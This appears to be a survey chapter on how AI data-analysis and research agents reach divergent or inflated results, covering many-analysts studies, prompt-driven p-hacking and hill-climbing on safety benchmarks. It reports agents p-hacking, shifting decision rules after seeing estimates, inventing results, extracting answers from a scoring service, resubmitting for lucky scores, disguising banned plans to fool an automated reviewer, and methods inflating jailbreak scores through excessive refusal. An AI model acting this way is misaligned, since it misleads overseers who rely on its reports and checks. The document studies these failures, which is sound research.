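When a language model also writes the analysis code, its choices about preparing the data can change the result. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models instructions like those a manager might give a junior analyst. The models had to combine 12 years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada, identify reappointments, calculate the reappointment rate for each department and year, and test whether departments that made more appointments had a different rate. Some models received the task all at once and others in five steps. Cui and Alexander also varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and ran each combination ten times, for 480 attempts in all.

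Runs with identical settings often produced different estimates, even at temperature zero. The estimates fell into clusters, which Cui and Alexander attribute mainly to data preparation. The instructions left some details open, such as how to order records with tied dates or what to do with missing department names, and the models handled them differently.

Most runs still found no significant relationship, as the human analyst had, and only a few of the runs given the whole task at once could have supported the opposite conclusion. The study covers only one task, and the models could not check their intermediate results, although research agents normally can.

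### Sampling the choices

Researchers can use many prompt wordings and judge models and average the results, as they do with questions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends labelling the same texts with several models, several prompts and repeated runs. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a smaller version, in which the same statements were presented as coming from a casual friend, in a neutral question and in a request to an expert. Researchers can also register their choices before the next model is released, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes.

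Averaging over several wordings reduces the effect of an unlucky choice. Zhang's 12 harmful rates for DeepSeek V3 have a mean of 26% and a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the 12 instructions were a random sample of reasonable wordings, the uncertainty in their average would be about 2.5 points. The extra grading costs little compared with training a model.

But an average depends on which prompts go into it. In the invented example, M reduces sycophancy by 3 points on average across the six combinations. If the researcher had not thought of the hesitant message, the average reduction would have been 6.5 points. If the company has messages from real users and can use them, they would give her a principled way to weight the prompts.

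Averaging across versions, like averaging across metrics, does not remove an error they all share. For example, if a model recognises all twenty wordings of a prompt as a test, averaging its results gives a precise estimate only of how it behaves in tests.

Averaging also can't settle a disagreement about what to measure. Across the three messages, M reduces sycophancy by 7 points under the lenient judge and increases it by 1 under the strict judge. The average, a 3-point reduction, matches neither definition. Someone has to decide whether a polite, evasive correction counts as giving way, and if the manager leaves the judge to a research agent, the agent makes that decision when it writes the grading instructions.

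## How far conclusions depend on who runs the analysis

Suppose the manager sends his one sentence about sycophancy to thirty researchers and gives them all the same models and transcripts. He could then see from the spread in their answers how much the result depends on whom he asked. Social scientists do this in many-analysts studies, and researchers have begun running such studies with AI agents in place of human teams. Using agents costs far less and also lets them reword the instruction to see whether the conclusion changes.

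### Human teams with the same data

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means that skin tone made no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with dark skin. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other variables, such as the player's position. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the spread.

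Brain imaging data go through more processing steps, so analysts have more choices to make. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. The teams tested nine hypotheses about which brain regions respond to gains and losses, and no two teams processed the scans in the same way. On one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant effect, and on three others almost none did. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% reported one, so the answer a reader got would have depended on which team wrote the paper. Some teams that disagreed had produced very similar maps of brain activity at an intermediate step. Their conclusions differed because of later choices, such as how strong a signal had to be to count as activity.

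Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits and public health care. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues randomly sampled 20 of these teams and weighted them equally. In that sample, about 22% of the statistical models showed a significant negative effect, 19% a significant positive one, and 59% neither. Breznau and colleagues had coded every decision they could identify in the teams' work, but these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates.

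Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test the same hypotheses on the same financial trading records, and called the variation in estimates across teams the nonstandard error. A standard error, by contrast, measures chance variation in the data. If 100 teams estimated M's effect and the middle half of their estimates ran from a 3-point to an 11-point reduction, the nonstandard error, measured as the width of that range, would be 8 points.

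In the finance study, the standard and nonstandard errors were similar in size, and the participants had underestimated the nonstandard error. The nonstandard error shrank after the teams received peer feedback, but more data would not necessarily shrink it. If the manager's researchers had four times as many test questions, their standard errors would halve, but those who prefer the lenient judge would still disagree with those who prefer the strict one.

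### A wider sample of published claims

The organisers of these studies may have picked unusually contested questions or unusually messy data. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) examines how typical the disagreement is, using a random sample of 100 studies from 2009 to 2018, balanced across disciplines. For each study, at least five analysts used the original data to re-analyse one claim, producing 504 re-analyses in all.

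In 74% of the re-analyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original study. Another 24% found no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% found the opposite effect. All the analysts upheld the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half upheld it for 80. If each analyst had an independent 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five would agree on about 22% of claims. The observed 34% suggests that some claims hold up under almost any reasonable analysis while others depend heavily on the analyst.

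Effect sizes were less stable than the conclusions. Aczel and colleagues converted them to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 of the original, and 57% were within 0.20. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 against 0.43 in the original papers. The original researchers may have favoured specifications that gave larger effects, or the new analysts may have favoured ones that gave smaller effects.

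Nearly half of the claims from experiments held up with every analyst, compared with less than a third of the claims from observational data. A test of M is an experiment, so this is mildly encouraging. But all of these projects gave the analysts data that had already been collected. The researcher who tests M also makes choices before the data exist, when she writes the prompts, selects the questions and picks the judge. The sample also left out studies whose data were unavailable or whose published results could not be reproduced. The analysts could read the original paper, which may have drawn some of them towards its methods.

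### Whether the teams answered the same question

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the red-card data and attributed the spread in results to an ambiguous research question. "Are referees more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players?" could mean whether such players receive more red cards overall, or whether a referee would treat the same player differently if his skin were lighter. The two readings call for different adjustments because each has its own estimand, the exact quantity an analysis aims to estimate. When Auspurg and Brüderl fixed one precise estimand and used theory to decide what to adjust for, the results varied only within a narrow range.

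The manager's sentence has the same weakness, since two researchers could choose different metrics for sycophancy and disagree without either making an error. So the criticism explains some of the disagreement, but it doesn't help a manager who receives only one report, because whoever ran the analysis decided which question the report answers.

Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) objected to the immigration study on other grounds, in a letter called *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*. Teams can disagree about statistical significance even when they estimate similar effect sizes. Suppose one team estimates that M reduces caving by 3 points and another by 2, each with a standard error of 1.4. The p-values are 0.03 and 0.15, so the first team reports an effect and the second doesn't. A manager who would adopt M only if it reduced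 caving by at least 10 points would decide against it on either estimate.

That objection fits the immigration study but not the others. In the red-card study, some teams found almost no bias and others found that dark skin more than doubled the odds of a red card. In the sample of 100 studies, 43% of the new estimates differed from the original by more than 0.20 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a small effect.

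### Agents in place of teams

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) compares the conclusions that people and agents drew from the red-card data. Three data scientists read the 29 human reports and scored each one from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, analysed the same data 100 times and scored its own conclusions on the same scale. The score was above 50 for 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agent runs. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's clustered around 70 and 40. Someone who ran the agent once would therefore usually get either a moderate yes or a weak no.

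The comparison is rough. The 76% corresponds to 22 reports, but only 20 of the teams found a significant effect, so the readers were more lenient than a significance test. The agent worked from altered versions of the task. In some runs the columns had meaningless names, and in others the question began with a strong statement that the answer was yes, or that it was no. These changes could explain part of the spread in its results. Its training data may also have included the well-known human study.

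Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI analysts the precise estimand that Auspurg and Brüderl had asked for. They used three datasets: the red-card records, a METR trial of how AI tools affect the time programmers take to finish a task, and American election surveys. The hypothesis for the surveys was that people who watch more television news have policy views that better match the political label they give themselves. In 4,946 runs, agents running on four language models worked alone from raw data to a written report and a verdict of "supported" or "not supported". A separate agent then audited each run by reading the whole transcript, including the code and its output.

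Even with the estimand fixed, estimates on the television question ranged from negative to positive among runs that passed the audit. The agents had chosen different regression methods, numbers of control variables and ways of computing standard errors, and only some had pooled the survey years.

A fuller specification narrowed the range much more. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the 29 red-card teams and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The new estimates clustered around that team's original figure. The test covered only one method and one dataset, but it supports Auspurg and Brüderl's point that vague instructions leave room for disagreement. It also suggests that a manager who wants a reproducible answer has to specify the method as well as the quantity to estimate.

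### Five ways to ask

Bertran and colleagues also gave the analysts five sets of instructions, called personas. The auditor passed 67% of runs overall, but the rate depended heavily on the persona.

| Instruction to the AI analyst | Share of runs the auditor excluded |
|---|---|
| Suspect that the hypothesis is false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Expect the hypothesis to be true, but stay transparent | 22% |
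| Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Maximise the evidence in favour by any means | 57% |

The share of runs reporting support for the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the last persona than with the sceptical one on the television question, and 66 points higher on the programming trial. Excluding the runs that failed the audit narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it.

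These gaps are weak evidence of how much ordinary differences in tone matter. The two most extreme personas included detailed instructions to p-hack by trying many transformations and subgroups, using one-sided tests, holding out no data for checking, and presenting the most supportive specification as the main result. The sceptical and believing personas, which differ only in what the agent is supposed to expect, gave fairly similar results.

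The audit also offers less protection than its exclusion rates suggest. If 57% of the runs under the most aggressive instruction fail, a user needs between two and three attempts on average to get a report that passes, which is a small obstacle when each attempt is cheap.

### A stated belief and a hundred models

Human analysts' beliefs may matter more than the first studies suggested. In the original analyses of the red-card and immigration projects, beliefs were only weakly associated with results. Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed the immigration project, comparing the 42 teams whose members had a stated position on immigration. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raised support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse.

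*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether agents would show the same pattern. Each agent received a short paragraph giving it one of two opposing beliefs and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It was not told to reach a particular result. It fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, with the earlier results in view, then chose one of the 100 models to report. Twenty agents per belief did this for each of four questions, on immigration, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

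On immigration, the human camps' estimates of how support changes with each additional percentage point of immigrants differed by 2.8 points on average. The two groups of agents differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. The other three questions also produced gaps in the expected direction. The gap in statistical significance was much larger among the agents than among the human teams. Z-statistics, which measure how many standard errors an estimate lies from zero, differed by 5.7 between the agent groups and 0.6 between the human camps.

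Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration data so that immigration had no real relation to attitudes. The agents' results still differed in the direction of their beliefs, by 0.008. Fixing the target quantity in advance didn't remove the divergence either, which is further evidence that a vague question was not its only cause.

According to the logs, the two groups got almost identical results in the first round. The results diverged as each agent used its own to decide what to try next, and diverged further when each agent chose its final model. Two agents with opposing beliefs both found, in a simple regression, that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration belief recorded this as a consistent finding. The other wrote that differences between countries probably distorted the result, and planned a model that would remove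 those differences. Both responses are reasonable, and a reviewer who read only one would see nothing odd.

Some single choices strongly affected the results. Models that measured immigration as the number of immigrants already in a country mostly gave negative results, while models that used the number arriving tended to give positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration belief had about twice the odds of using arrivals as agents with the opposite belief. This required no falsification, because the question "does immigration reduce support for welfare?" doesn't specify which number to use.

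### Estimates and verdicts

An agent can also change its conclusions without changing its estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues examined estimates and conclusions separately. They had Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running on GPT-5.5, test the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent ran the test 20 times under each of three prompts. One prompt was neutral, one gave the agent a belief that the hypothesis is true, and one told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

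| Agent | Prompt | Estimates significantly in the hypothesised direction | Runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Stated belief | 18.6% | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Select favourable results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | Neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex | Stated belief | 26.5% | 4 of 20 |
| Codex | Select favourable results | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

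The stated belief had no effect that Alizadeh and colleagues could distinguish from chance. The instruction to select favourable results changed Claude Code's verdict in most runs but changed its estimates little. The same instruction barely affected Codex.

The agents' planning documents suggest how the verdicts changed. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of the 20 Claude Code plans set out a decision rule, such as declaring support only if four of six outcomes showed a significant negative effect. Under the third prompt, eight did. Alizadeh and colleagues emphasise the missing rules, since at least ten of the 12 plans without one ended in a verdict of support. But 18 runs reached that verdict in total, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule did too. Written conclusions that cited a rule fell from ten to two. A rule in the plan therefore gave little protection unless the agent applied it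 at the end.

A sceptical reader could catch this failure by comparing the estimates with the verdict. In one run, the agent reported support because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the right direction, a standard it had introduced after seeing them. Readers who knew the original plan would notice the new standard, but those who read only the summary would miss it.

The experiment is compatible with Miao and colleagues' finding that belief alone changes results. They compared two opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger difference in results than one belief and a neutral prompt. They also required every agent to fit 100 models and report one, which gives a belief many opportunities to influence the result. The experiment had 20 runs per prompt, so the rise from two verdicts of support to five could easily be chance, and a modest effect could have gone undetected.

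### Asking for a finding

The wording of a request can decide whether an agent will p-hack. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues pressed the two agents for significant results on data from published studies. The agents tended to refuse open requests to p-hack. They carried out the same search when the researchers presented it as a responsible way to report uncertainty, by asking for the upper bound of the plausible estimates. Ordinary or mildly slanted wording changed the estimates only modestly.

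A request that doesn't sound improper can also lead agents to report results selectively. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The share of reports containing a p-value of 0.05 or less ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98%, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. The share would be 5% with a single planned test, about 54% if a researcher reported the best of 15 independent tests, and about 98% with the best of 76. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not solve the problem because the set of analyses they counted also depended on the data.

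New models were released between these studies, so the size of an instruction's effect is hard to pin down, but its direction is more consistent. If the manager adds that he is fairly confident M works, he will probably shift the result a little, and by more if the agent fits a hundred models before choosing one. If he asks for the strongest evidence that M works, some agents will probably find it whether or not M does anything. Neutral wording avoids that bias, but he still gets only one of a wide range of possible results, since the runs with neutral instructions also disagreed with one another.

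### What a reviewer can see in one report

Miao and colleagues had reviewers check the agents' reports for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. The reviewers saw the question, a description of the data and a summary of the chosen specification, which is roughly what a published paper provides. The summary did not mention the 99 other models. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%, and passed reports from opposing personas at similar rates. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field reviewed 40 of the reports, with three people on each, and at least two of the three passed 31, or 78%.

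The pass rates are weaker evidence of quality than they seem. Agreement between pairs of human reviewers was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. On average, individual reviewers passed 69% of the reports and found a major error in the rest. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, but a reviewer who passed everything would have matched it on 31. Some of the opposing conclusions may therefore rest on real mistakes that better reviewers would catch. But even a very good reviewer couldn't tell from a correct report how the agent had chosen the analysis in it.

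Reviewers can check more when they can see how the analysis was done. Bertran and colleagues' auditor had the full transcripts, and it flagged searches for favourable specifications far more often in runs where the agents had been instructed to search for them. It could also check whether reported numbers matched the code's output. This check matters because some agents in the pilot runs had invented their results, and others had repeated published findings on the red-card data without analysing it.

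Even an honest report can leave out choices that change the numbers. Alizadeh and colleagues had agents try to reproduce 72 published coefficients from an earlier immigration paper. With the original code, the agents matched all of them. With only the description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% of the coefficients and Codex for 78%, but they almost never matched the exact figures. The immigration paper and its supplement did not explain four decisions about preparing the data, including what to do with the code 999,996, which meant that a person had not stated their income. The agents made different reasonable guesses in different runs, so the number of people in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000.

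Asking an AI system how far to trust a result is not enough either. Rewolinski and colleagues had a supervising agent read each conclusion and its code, then estimate how often a repeat of the analysis would give a more positive answer. On real data, its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual frequency in the other runs. On data with shuffled columns, where there was nothing to find, the correlation was 0.18.

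Repeated runs were more informative. Rewolinski and colleagues ran Codex 100 times on each of 11 real datasets and 100 times on shuffled copies. They accepted a positive conclusion only if the average answer was yes and the answers on the real data overlapped little with those on the shuffled data. Five datasets passed, but at least one run on every dataset gave a positive answer, so a user could have obtained a confident report on any of them. Miao and colleagues also use repeated runs, to calculate how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that agents produce.

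Gunsilius and colleagues use reruns to estimate how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. Suppose an agent tests M in many ways and reports one analysis with a p-value of 0.04. The researchers draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's final code on each. They then sort the samples into those where this analysis gives a p-value of 0.04 or less and those where it gives a higher one. Next they start the agent afresh on samples from each group, with the original prompt and no memory, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again. If u is the reported p-value, a₁ the share of reruns that choose the analysis on the favourable samples and a₀ the share on the others, the corrected p-value is

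u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often whether or not the result looks good, the p-value stays at 0.04. If it chooses the analysis 60% of the time when the result looks good and 20% of the time when it doesn't, the corrected value is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.192), or about 0.11. In simulations, the correction reduced the high false-positive rates to near 5%. Applying it to the immigration data showed that GPT-6-Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when that analysis was significant, although the agent had explicitly tried to limit its search.

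The method works only if the agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often, which is unlikely after a request as open as "find me something interesting". It also works only if nobody changed the prompt in response to the data. If the manager reads the first report, tells the agent to concentrate on the history questions and starts it again, he has made part of the selection himself, and rerunning the agent with his second prompt will not reveal that.

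## Research agents that search for the best score

The manager makes one choice in response to a result when he reads a first report and restarts the agent with instructions to concentrate on the history questions. An agent that works towards a high score makes hundreds of such choices on its own. It proposes a training method, trains a model with it, sends the model to a scoring program and compares the result with a leaderboard to decide what to try next. Researchers call this hill-climbing because the agent keeps the changes that raise the score and drops the others.

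Suppose an agent is improving method M and can see its score on 200 sycophancy questions. It adds training conversations in which the user insists, and keeps them because the score rises from 70% to 73%. It then shortens the corrections, but undoes the change when the score falls to 71%. Each step has a reason, and the log is honest. But 3 points is within the noise of a 200-question test. With a different 200 questions, the insistent conversations might have lowered the score, the agent would have dropped them, and every later step would have started from a different version of the method. Gelman and Loken described an analyst whose choice of statistical test depends on the data. Hill-climbing repeats that dependence at every step, so the method an agent reaches after 150 scores depends on all of them.

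### What each score reveals about the test

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began a general study of how statistical guarantees change when an analyst chooses her hypotheses as she goes. If she writes down m questions in advance, the sample she needs to answer them all accurately grows only with the logarithm of m, so 1,000 questions take about three times as much data as 10. If she picks each question after seeing exact answers to the earlier ones, the sample may have to grow in proportion to m, so 1,000 questions could take a hundred times as much data as 10.

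Each score gives an agent some information about the particular questions in the test. A score on 200 yes-or-no questions can take 201 values, so it contains at most 7.7 bits of information, and the whole answer key is only 200 bits. After a few dozen scores, an agent could in principle have as much information as the key contains. An agent that hill-climbs honestly doesn't try to collect this information, but it still picks up some, because every change it keeps did well on those 200 questions.

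Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, measured the effect on random data. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no method's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 most strongly correlated in a vote. The vote predicted the label correctly for over 63% of the test records.

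Picking the single luckiest of the 10,000 attributes would have given about 52%. The other 11 points came from adding up many small chance gains. An agent also adds up chance gains when it builds each new change on the ones it has kept. Calculations that treat the winner as the luckiest of k separate tries can therefore understate the bias of a long search.

### Test sets that can be reused

The standard remedy is to use fresh data for each round, but splitting a dataset among 150 rounds leaves very little for each. Kaggle, a company that runs data-analysis competitions, compromises by scoring entries on one test set throughout a competition and on an unused one at the end. Dwork and colleagues reported that comparing the two sets of scores often reveals significant overfitting, meaning that the entries had adapted to the first test set.

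Their 2015 paper describes a reusable holdout. The analyst can study the training data freely but can use the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout. For each method she submits, the program compares the average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training score, and she learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. The program also adds noise to the threshold so she can't find the exact cut-off.

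In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier. In theory, the number of queries Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that overfit stays below roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) gives this limit as a reason for proposing an alternative that returns only a yes or a no.

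The guarantee is hard to use on a benchmark of a few hundred questions. With the constants in the proof, keeping 150 answers within 10 points of the truth, with 95% confidence, takes about 1.4 million held-out examples even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with much looser settings, to which the guarantee does not apply. The method also protects only against overfitting to chance features of one sample. If a benchmark has a flaw that affects every question, a method that exploits the flaw will score equally well on the training and held-out questions, so Thresholdout will not detect the problem.

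A simpler measure is to limit how many scores an agent can request. In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed cheating only when it was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and still cheated in the same ways. A cap also does little to prevent scores from rising through luck, because most of the expected gain from picking the best of many equally good methods comes in the first ten tries.

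### A strong model with a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues wanted a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, as the teacher and a larger one, Qwen3-4B-Base, as the student. In the main task, the teacher labelled which of two chat replies was better, with many mistakes, and the agents had to train the student on those labels so that it learned the task without learning the mistakes. They called the score "performance gap recovered". If w is the teacher's accuracy, c the accuracy of the student trained on correct labels, and a the accuracy of the student trained with the agent's method, the score is

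(a − w) / (c − w).

In a made-up example, the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ideally trained student 80%. The researchers' best tuned method, which scored 0.23, would then be right 64.6% of the time, and the agents' best, which scored 0.97, would be right 79.4% of the time. Dividing by the 20-point gap also magnifies noise, since one point of accuracy changes the score by 0.05.

The nine agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and their 800 hours of work cost roughly $18,000. The test questions included some from sources that the training data did not cover. The agents received no labels for them.

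The agents used their unlimited submissions to exploit random variation in test scores. In the extreme case, an agent trained a method with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. Reporting the best seed overstates a method once, but this loop can add to the overstatement in each generation, because each new model learns from one selected partly for its luck on the test.

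The agents also found shortcuts in the data. In the mathematics task, where the student had to judge whether an answer was correct, they found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often the right one. In the coding task, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be right. Agents also ran the candidate programs to see whether they worked, and extracted some answers from the scoring service. Wen and colleagues had removed the patterns they could think of, but none of them had predicted what the agents would do.

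Some of these shortcuts would be good methods in another setting. Taking the most frequent answer can be a good way to get correct mathematical answers, and running a program is an excellent way to check it. But this study was about learning from a weak teacher, and the shortcuts make the teacher unnecessary. The score doesn't show this problem, and testing on questions from a different source didn't reveal it either, because shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data worked on those questions too.

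Wen and colleagues therefore ran the search on the chat data, which had proved harder to exploit, and kept mathematics and coding for a separate check. They tested two of the agents' methods on those tasks, allowing changes only to the settings. The best-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker on code.

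Wen and colleagues also tried one leading method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data, at production scale. They used Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about helpful chat replies. The method estimates how likely the teacher's label is to be wrong for each example and combines that with the student's own guess. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect the gain was small because they elicited the model's guesses too crudely, by asking only for a one-letter choice. That may be right, but it is untested and concerns only one method, so it is still unclear whether the agents' methods help at that scale.

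### Ten faults and 1,601 methods

Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should test agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues came closer to this. The agents saw their scores on the visible benchmarks but never the test questions, and the hidden benchmark for each fault measured it in a different form. The table shows how much of the gap to a perfect score the winning method closed on the visible benchmarks, along with the results of the two further tests.

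| Fault | Gap closed on visible benchmarks | What the hidden benchmark changed | Size of larger model, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the real goal) | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | A model that uses tools | 2× |
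| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | An unseen family of disguises | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Short scenes and new occupations | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A regulation held back from a visible benchmark | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from a visible benchmark | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
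| Sycophancy | 26% | False assumptions over several turns | 2× |

The top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. If the methods had done nothing, the chance of ten improvements would be about 1 in 1,000. The researchers also used the hidden scores to choose methods for the later tests, so those scores were not an independent check on the chosen methods. The chosen methods still improved the larger models.

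The researchers did not use the final test, an audit with a tool called Petri, to select anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, talked to the trained model for one, three or five turns, and graded its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every fault and at almost every conversation length. This is good evidence that hill-climbing found real improvements, at least in small models and for the forms of each fault that the benchmarks cover. Two of the hidden benchmarks, for privacy and power seeking, were separate parts of benchmarks the agents had been improving on, so they are easier tests than the others.

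A monitoring program flagged possible cheating in the agents' logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 read each flagged log in full. It confirmed 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, in three overlapping groups:

- 26 resubmitted an unchanged model or method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- 10 built training data that imitated a benchmark's format.
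- 8 tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve each method, for example by disguising a banned plan.

Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported winner. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the 2.4% counts only fairly visible cheating. It is also a poor guide to bias in the winning scores. Resubmitting an unchanged method breaks the rule, but most of the luck in a long search comes from permitted steps, such as resubmitting with a slightly different learning rate, which also gives the agent another chance at a lucky score.

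### How much of the winning score is luck

Chen and colleagues don't estimate how far picking the best of about 150 methods inflates the winning score, but the published details allow a rough calculation. If all the methods are equally good, the best score exceeds their true quality on average by

b × σ × √(1 − ρ),

where b is the expected best score in standard deviations (about 2.65 for 150 methods), σ is the noise in one score and ρ is, as before, the correlation between scores.

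The benchmarks have around 200 questions each. Suppose the untrained model passes half the questions on each of four benchmarks and every method raises this to 70%, which closes 40% of the gap to a perfect score. The standard error of each pass rate is about 3.2 points, or 6.5% of the 50-point gap. Averaging over four benchmarks halves this to about 3.2%. The best of 150 methods would then seem to close nearly 49% of the gap instead of 40%. If the methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5 because they all face the same questions, the best would seem to close about 46%.

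Real methods differ in quality, which reduces the bias, because the winner then has to be good as well as lucky. If the methods' true quality has a standard deviation of q, and the noise is independent, the expected bias is

b × σ² / √(σ² + q²).

If q is 15 points and the noise is the same, the bias falls to about 1.8 points. So luck probably added between 2 and 9 points to a typical winning score. That is small next to the 82% for deception but could be a large part of the 26% for sycophancy.

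The estimate is too low when one visible benchmark hardly improves, because the geometric mean is very sensitive to its lowest value. A method that closes 70%, 30% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 22% overall. If luck adds 6.5 points to the lowest result, the overall score rises to 29%. The estimate also leaves out random variation from the training seed and the effect of stacking lucky changes.

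Another experiment gives a rough limit on how much of the score could be luck. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. These agents could construct any examples they liked, and they proposed more methods than the agents in any other run. Their best method closed only 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% when agents could use any training objective. The questions and judges were the same, so many chances to get lucky don't by themselves produce a score of 26%. However, luck can add more to a method that already improves every benchmark, so 4.5% isn't a strict limit.

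### Where the gains stopped

The same kinds of test also showed failures. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one visible prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks, both visible in the main study, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). But it closed 69.4% on the benchmark that the main study had kept hidden, so a researcher who checked only that benchmark would have concluded that the method generalised well.

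They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each optimising a different benchmark. Every team raised its own score, and the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap. On three benchmarks that no winner had been trained to improve, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team. Many methods raised the visible score by making the model refuse more. On one benchmark, methods that a separate check rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, against 28.6% for those it accepted, so without the check the leaderboard would have favoured models that refuse too much.

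Agents can use the slack in any check that has a tolerance. In the main study, a method failed the ability check only if its whole confidence interval lay below the untrained model's, so a drop of up to 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores on the instruction-following test fell for the reported method on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five. Any one drop could be chance, but if the methods did no harm, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The agents had no reason to avoid losses that didn't count against them on the leaderboard.

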